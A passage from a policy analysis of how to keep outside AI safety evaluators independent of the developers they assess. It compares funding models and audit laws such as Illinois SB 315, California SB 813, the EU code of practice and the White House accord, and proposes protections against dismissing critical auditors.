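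The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposed that the US government create a body to accredit evaluators and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay a fee. Private auditors would do the testing under government oversight because, the memo argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

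In November Kalkar and colleagues went further and argued for a compulsory fund. They compare it with the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards official reviews of their products. A public body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

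| | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading developers, possibly with donors | Developers that opt in | Companies that develop AI, and later those that use it |
| Who assigns evaluators | An independent nonprofit | The clearinghouse | A fund administrator with an allocation committee |
| Can a developer stay out? | Yes | Yes | No |

A voluntary fund depends on the same goodwill that evaluators depend on now. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still needs the company to add more money.

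In the running example, suppose that a developer can't reject an individual evaluator but can leave the fund, and that a critical report raises the chance of its leaving by 10 percentage points. The threshold for dissent then falls from 12 to 4. But if the developer leaves, the fund can't send anyone else to test the developer's next model, so the public may lose more than it would if one evaluator were replaced by another. A law requiring developers to take part in the fund would prevent this.

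Not all developers want to give up the choice of evaluator. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which favours licensed evaluators, notes that under OpenAI's policy proposal, developers would hire their own auditors.

### Cost, competence and capture

A central fund looks affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that Gujarat's reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but stressed that these figures rest on strong assumptions. No comparable estimate exists for AI, but a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending would hardly affect a leading developer's plans. A flat fee could burden a smaller developer, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale.

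Finding enough competent evaluators would be harder. In the second year of the experiment, Gujarat had 34 working audit firms, all certified by the regulator to measure the same pollutants. A fund that assigned AI evaluators by lottery might send a specialist in biological risk to judge an argument about scheming. If it drew only from qualified organisations, it might have just two or three to choose from, and a developer could often guess which one it would get. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors have to do a lot of initial work of this kind.

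Repeat measurements would also be less decisive, because two evaluators who judge the same safety argument may disagree, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A fund could pay for accuracy on questions with a checkable answer, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with a second opinion on a disputed judgement would be risky, because they might start to write what they expected their colleagues to say. Kalkar and colleagues would instead pay evaluators for following an approved plan and set money aside for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

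The fund could also be captured. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. A central fund would stop this shopping around, but developers could still try to influence the people who run it. Even a board with a majority of public members can drift towards the industry as those members' interests change. A fund under government oversight could also face political pressure like that reported at the American testing centre.

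Capture would do more damage in a centralised system. An evaluator that works with four developers may lose a quarter of its access by offending one of them, but could lose all of it by offending the fund. Published rules for assignments, fixed terms for the people who make the assignments, and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. So would keeping some philanthropic money outside the fund to support evaluators it stops using.

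Centralisation also creates a security problem. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A fund that only assigned and paid evaluators would be a less tempting target than one that also stored their findings.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer would risk its own money if it accepted a weak safety argument, so it would have a reason to want frank evaluators. It would also have some power to get them access, since it could refuse to cover a developer that kept them out. But an insurer cares about the claims it may have to pay, which could be much smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. Developers could also look for the least demanding insurer,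 much as Gujarat's plants looked for lenient auditors.

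## Laws that require outside audits: Illinois and its alternatives

A central fund can protect evaluators only if a law stops developers from leaving it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its law should ensure that an audit takes place every year and that the public sees at least a redacted report. But each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

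### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on large developers, but neither state required audits.

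The Act's audit rule covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to hire an auditor starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new model. It also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

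This is a narrower job than judging whether a model is safe. The developer sets the danger thresholds in its own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance even if it thought the thresholds were far too high. An auditor that shared METR's objections to Anthropic's employee survey might also have struggled to report them as a breach. It would have had to show that Anthropic's claims were materially misleading, and the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

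An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But Illinois won't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so the developer is the first to judge who qualifies. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the free tokens METR uses in its research would count.

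The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the audit's results. It must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. It can make auditors read these on its premises, restrict their notes and copying, and bind them to confidentiality. The Act does not expressly entitle an auditor to test a model, before or after release.

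The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and a summary of it. The developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state attorney general can also request the report, but the developer may redact that copy on the same grounds.

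These terms are better for a critic than most contracts that evaluators signed in 2026. The auditor must reach a conclusion, so criticism is part of the job, and the developer must publish the report even if it is unfavourable.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies covered. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court counted one violation a year, a developer that skipped its audit for ten years would owe at most $28 million, which is less than 0.6% of ten years' revenue for even the smallest company covered. The embarrassment might hurt it more. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report might not appear until 2029. It also doesn't let officials stop a release because of a bad report.

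### Four separate guarantees

A law on outside audits can guarantee four different things:

- **Some audit happens.** The developer can't respond to criticism by ending all outside scrutiny.
- **A particular evaluator gets access.** A law could entitle a named institute, or every licensed evaluator, to test a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute has no such right.
- **The developer can't dismiss an evaluator for its findings.** This would have to cover a refusal to renew a contract as well as an early end to one.
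- **The public sees the findings.** The developer may still redact some of the evidence.

The table scores five schemes on these guarantees.

| Scheme | Some audit happens | A particular evaluator gets access | No dismissal for findings | The public sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No | Yes, with redactions |
| EU code of practice, provision on external evaluators | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | No | No | Not under this provision |
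| California SB 813 | No | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | No | No | No known duty |

None of them clearly provides either of the two middle guarantees, which matter most to an evaluator deciding whether to dissent.

### How the alternatives compare

The European code is closer than Illinois's law to METR's and Apollo's work because it concerns tests of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code is already in use, but companies don't have to sign it. It also excuses a signatory that searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. Signatories choose their evaluators, so they can replace a critic. Even the European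 Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos model by agreement. It confirmed the deal on 1 June 2026, after the model's April launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues explain that a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be verifiers need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one. Illinois will require developers to hire outside evaluators but won't have a list of approved ones. A developer could meet that requirement by hiring a verifier that California had approved, but Illinois doesn't require this.

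Connecticut instead gives developers an incentive to seek outside assessment. Its pilot scheme, enacted in May, lets the state choose up to five verifiers, and a company that passes their assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This also gives companies a reason to look for the verifier most likely to pass them.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as only introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Kalkar and colleagues' summary doesn't cover who would choose the verifier, whether a developer could dismiss it, or what the public would see.

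A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also license verifiers, but large developers would hire their own, according to DLA Piper (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that it would protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. A developer couldn't easily sue a verifier that criticised it, but could still hire a different one. The draft would also override some state laws on AI governance, possibly including Illinois's.

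The White House accord will put outside auditors in place soonest. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that an external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's internal controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

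On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so some auditors may have little to audit when they start. Direct access to the board could help an auditor whose findings embarrass the managers it deals with. But the announced terms do not require those findings to be published, and the auditor is hired by the company it audits.

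### How a developer could still replace a critic

Suppose that in 2028 an Illinois auditor finds that a developer released a model without finishing a test its framework required. The developer pays the auditor in full, publishes the report with a few lawful redactions, and hires another firm for 2029. The developer appears to have complied with the Act's audit rules. The ban on payment by results covers the current fee, but the auditor may care more about next year's contract. Other audit firms would also notice that their competitor lost a contract after criticizing its client.

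If the auditor shared a critical draft, the developer could end the contract before the report was finished and hire another firm. The duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the audit report, and the Act has no rule about drafts or abandoned audits. If the attorney general learned of this, they might regard it as evasion.

The Act's whistleblower protections bar a developer from punishing employees who manage serious safety risks if they report dangers or violations. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, as amended, probably also bars an audit firm from punishing its staff for reporting a violation. But neither law stops a developer from dropping the audit firm.

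A mandate gives an auditor some bargaining power because the developer has to hire somebody. But Illinois has no licensing requirement to keep out newcomers, and a single firm that is sure to take the work can remove that power, just as it can with a pact among evaluators.

Harsher consequences for a bad finding could make developers more tempted to replace their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would then have a strong reason to avoid the evaluator most likely to find one.

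The Illinois Act gives even less to evaluators that test models before release. A developer's report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer doesn't have to involve any before release. An evaluator that had lost access could not use the annual audit to get it back.

A developer's own framework could indirectly protect outside evaluators. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and breaking it carries the same penalties as skipping the audit. If a developer promised in its framework to give evaluators 20 business days with each model and not to drop any of them over their findings, the attorney general could probably enforce that promise. The developer could later withdraw the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Evaluators and their supporters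 could press for such promises without waiting for a new law.

### Giving critics legal protection

The most direct remedy is for a public body to assign the auditor, as Gujarat now does. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspections are already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

If developers keep the power to choose their auditors, fixed terms could help. Suppose an auditor has a secure three-year term with one round of work a year. If it dissents in the first year, the developer can't take away the next two rounds, and the threshold for dissent in the running example falls from 12 to about 7.7. But by the final year the threshold is back at 12, because all the auditor's later work depends on renewal. A single term that the developer can't renew would remove this pressure, especially if the auditor also had to wait a few years before taking other work from the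 company. However, each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

A law could also let developers dismiss an auditor only for stated causes, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly missing deadlines. The developer would have to prove the cause to an independent panel before the auditor left. If the panel blocked two out of three retaliatory dismissals, the risk of losing access after dissent would fall from 30% to 10%, and the threshold would fall to 4. The panel would have to watch for pretexts. For example, a developer that bans notes could treat one forgotten notebook as a security breach.

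Illinois could easily adopt a milder version. American listed companies that change their financial auditors must report recent disagreements with them, and must ask the outgoing auditor whether it agrees with the company's account. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could still replace a critical auditor, but the public would know about the dispute and the next auditor would know what to examine.

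Protecting evaluators from dismissal does little to help if the developer stops answering their questions. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to settle disputes about access. The evaluator would record what it needed and why, and the developer could offer an alternative. If they couldn't agree, the authority would make a final and binding decision. If the developer still didn't provide the information, the evaluator would state publicly what it couldn't assess. Kalkar and colleagues would accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, so that a developer couldn't get a clean report by withholding records.

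This problem already occurs in public audits. Kalkar and colleagues recount how Michigan's state auditors asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system that an outside company had built. The agency depended on that company for the data and did not provide complete, timely records, which hampered later audits.

Arbitration suits a yearly audit better than a test before release. An evaluator with eight days can't wait a month for a ruling. The law could delay the release until the arbitrator decided, but developers would object strongly and an evaluator could abuse the power to cause a delay. A weaker rule would let the release go ahead if the developer disclosed the dispute on the same day.

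### Security, expertise and political control

Each additional evaluator with access is another possible source of leaks. Illinois lets developers impose strict security on auditors, though an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to check a complicated safety argument. Kalkar and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and their staff, and withdrawing the designation of any evaluator that mishandles confidential information. Guaranteeing access to one or two assigned evaluators would carry less risk than guaranteeing it to every licensed one, so a law could protect critics without opening each model to all of them.

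Expertise is also scarce. The statute "describes a profession that does not exist", according to the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of OpenAI's published blueprint for federal AI rules, arguing that its main requirements, including third-party audits, depended on prerequisites that OpenAI had not spelled out. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but AI evaluators have few settled methods to apply.

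Auditors' inexperience may be a bigger problem than their number. If Illinois covered ten developers and each audit took eight people three months, the audits would take the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. A field of a few hundred people could spare them, but would have less time to test new models. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to train more people. The White House accord gives six companies only until the end of December to hire somebody, which favours large consultancies with staff available and firms that already work with the six companies.

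A shortage of qualified auditors can protect one who criticizes a developer, because the developer may not find a competent replacement. As more firms qualify, that protection will weaken and rules against dismissing auditors will matter more.

Political control is the hardest objection to answer, because most of the remedies give officials more power. The FRONTIER AI Act would put licensing under the Department of Commerce, whose testing centre has reportedly come under White House influence. If an evaluator works with four developers, and access to each is worth 40 as in the running example, losing its licence would mean a loss of 160. Even a 10% risk of losing its licence after a dissent would put the threshold at 16, higher than when it risked losing access to only one developer.

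Secrecy would make such pressure harder to detect. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected to a confidential process that gave the federal government priority access to frontier models. Like a central fund, a licensing system would need published rules and a right of appeal, and officials should give written reasons for each decision. Vague grounds for revoking a licence would be risky even in a well-meant law. A bill in Ohio, for example, would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. The field changes so fast that an official could argue this about almost any method.

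Several licensing authorities would be safer than one, since an evaluator that lost its federal licence might keep its Californian designation. But this would help only if developers could still use that evaluator to meet their legal duties. Illinois avoids the risk of a lost licence by giving no official the power to choose or license auditors, which leaves the choice to developers.
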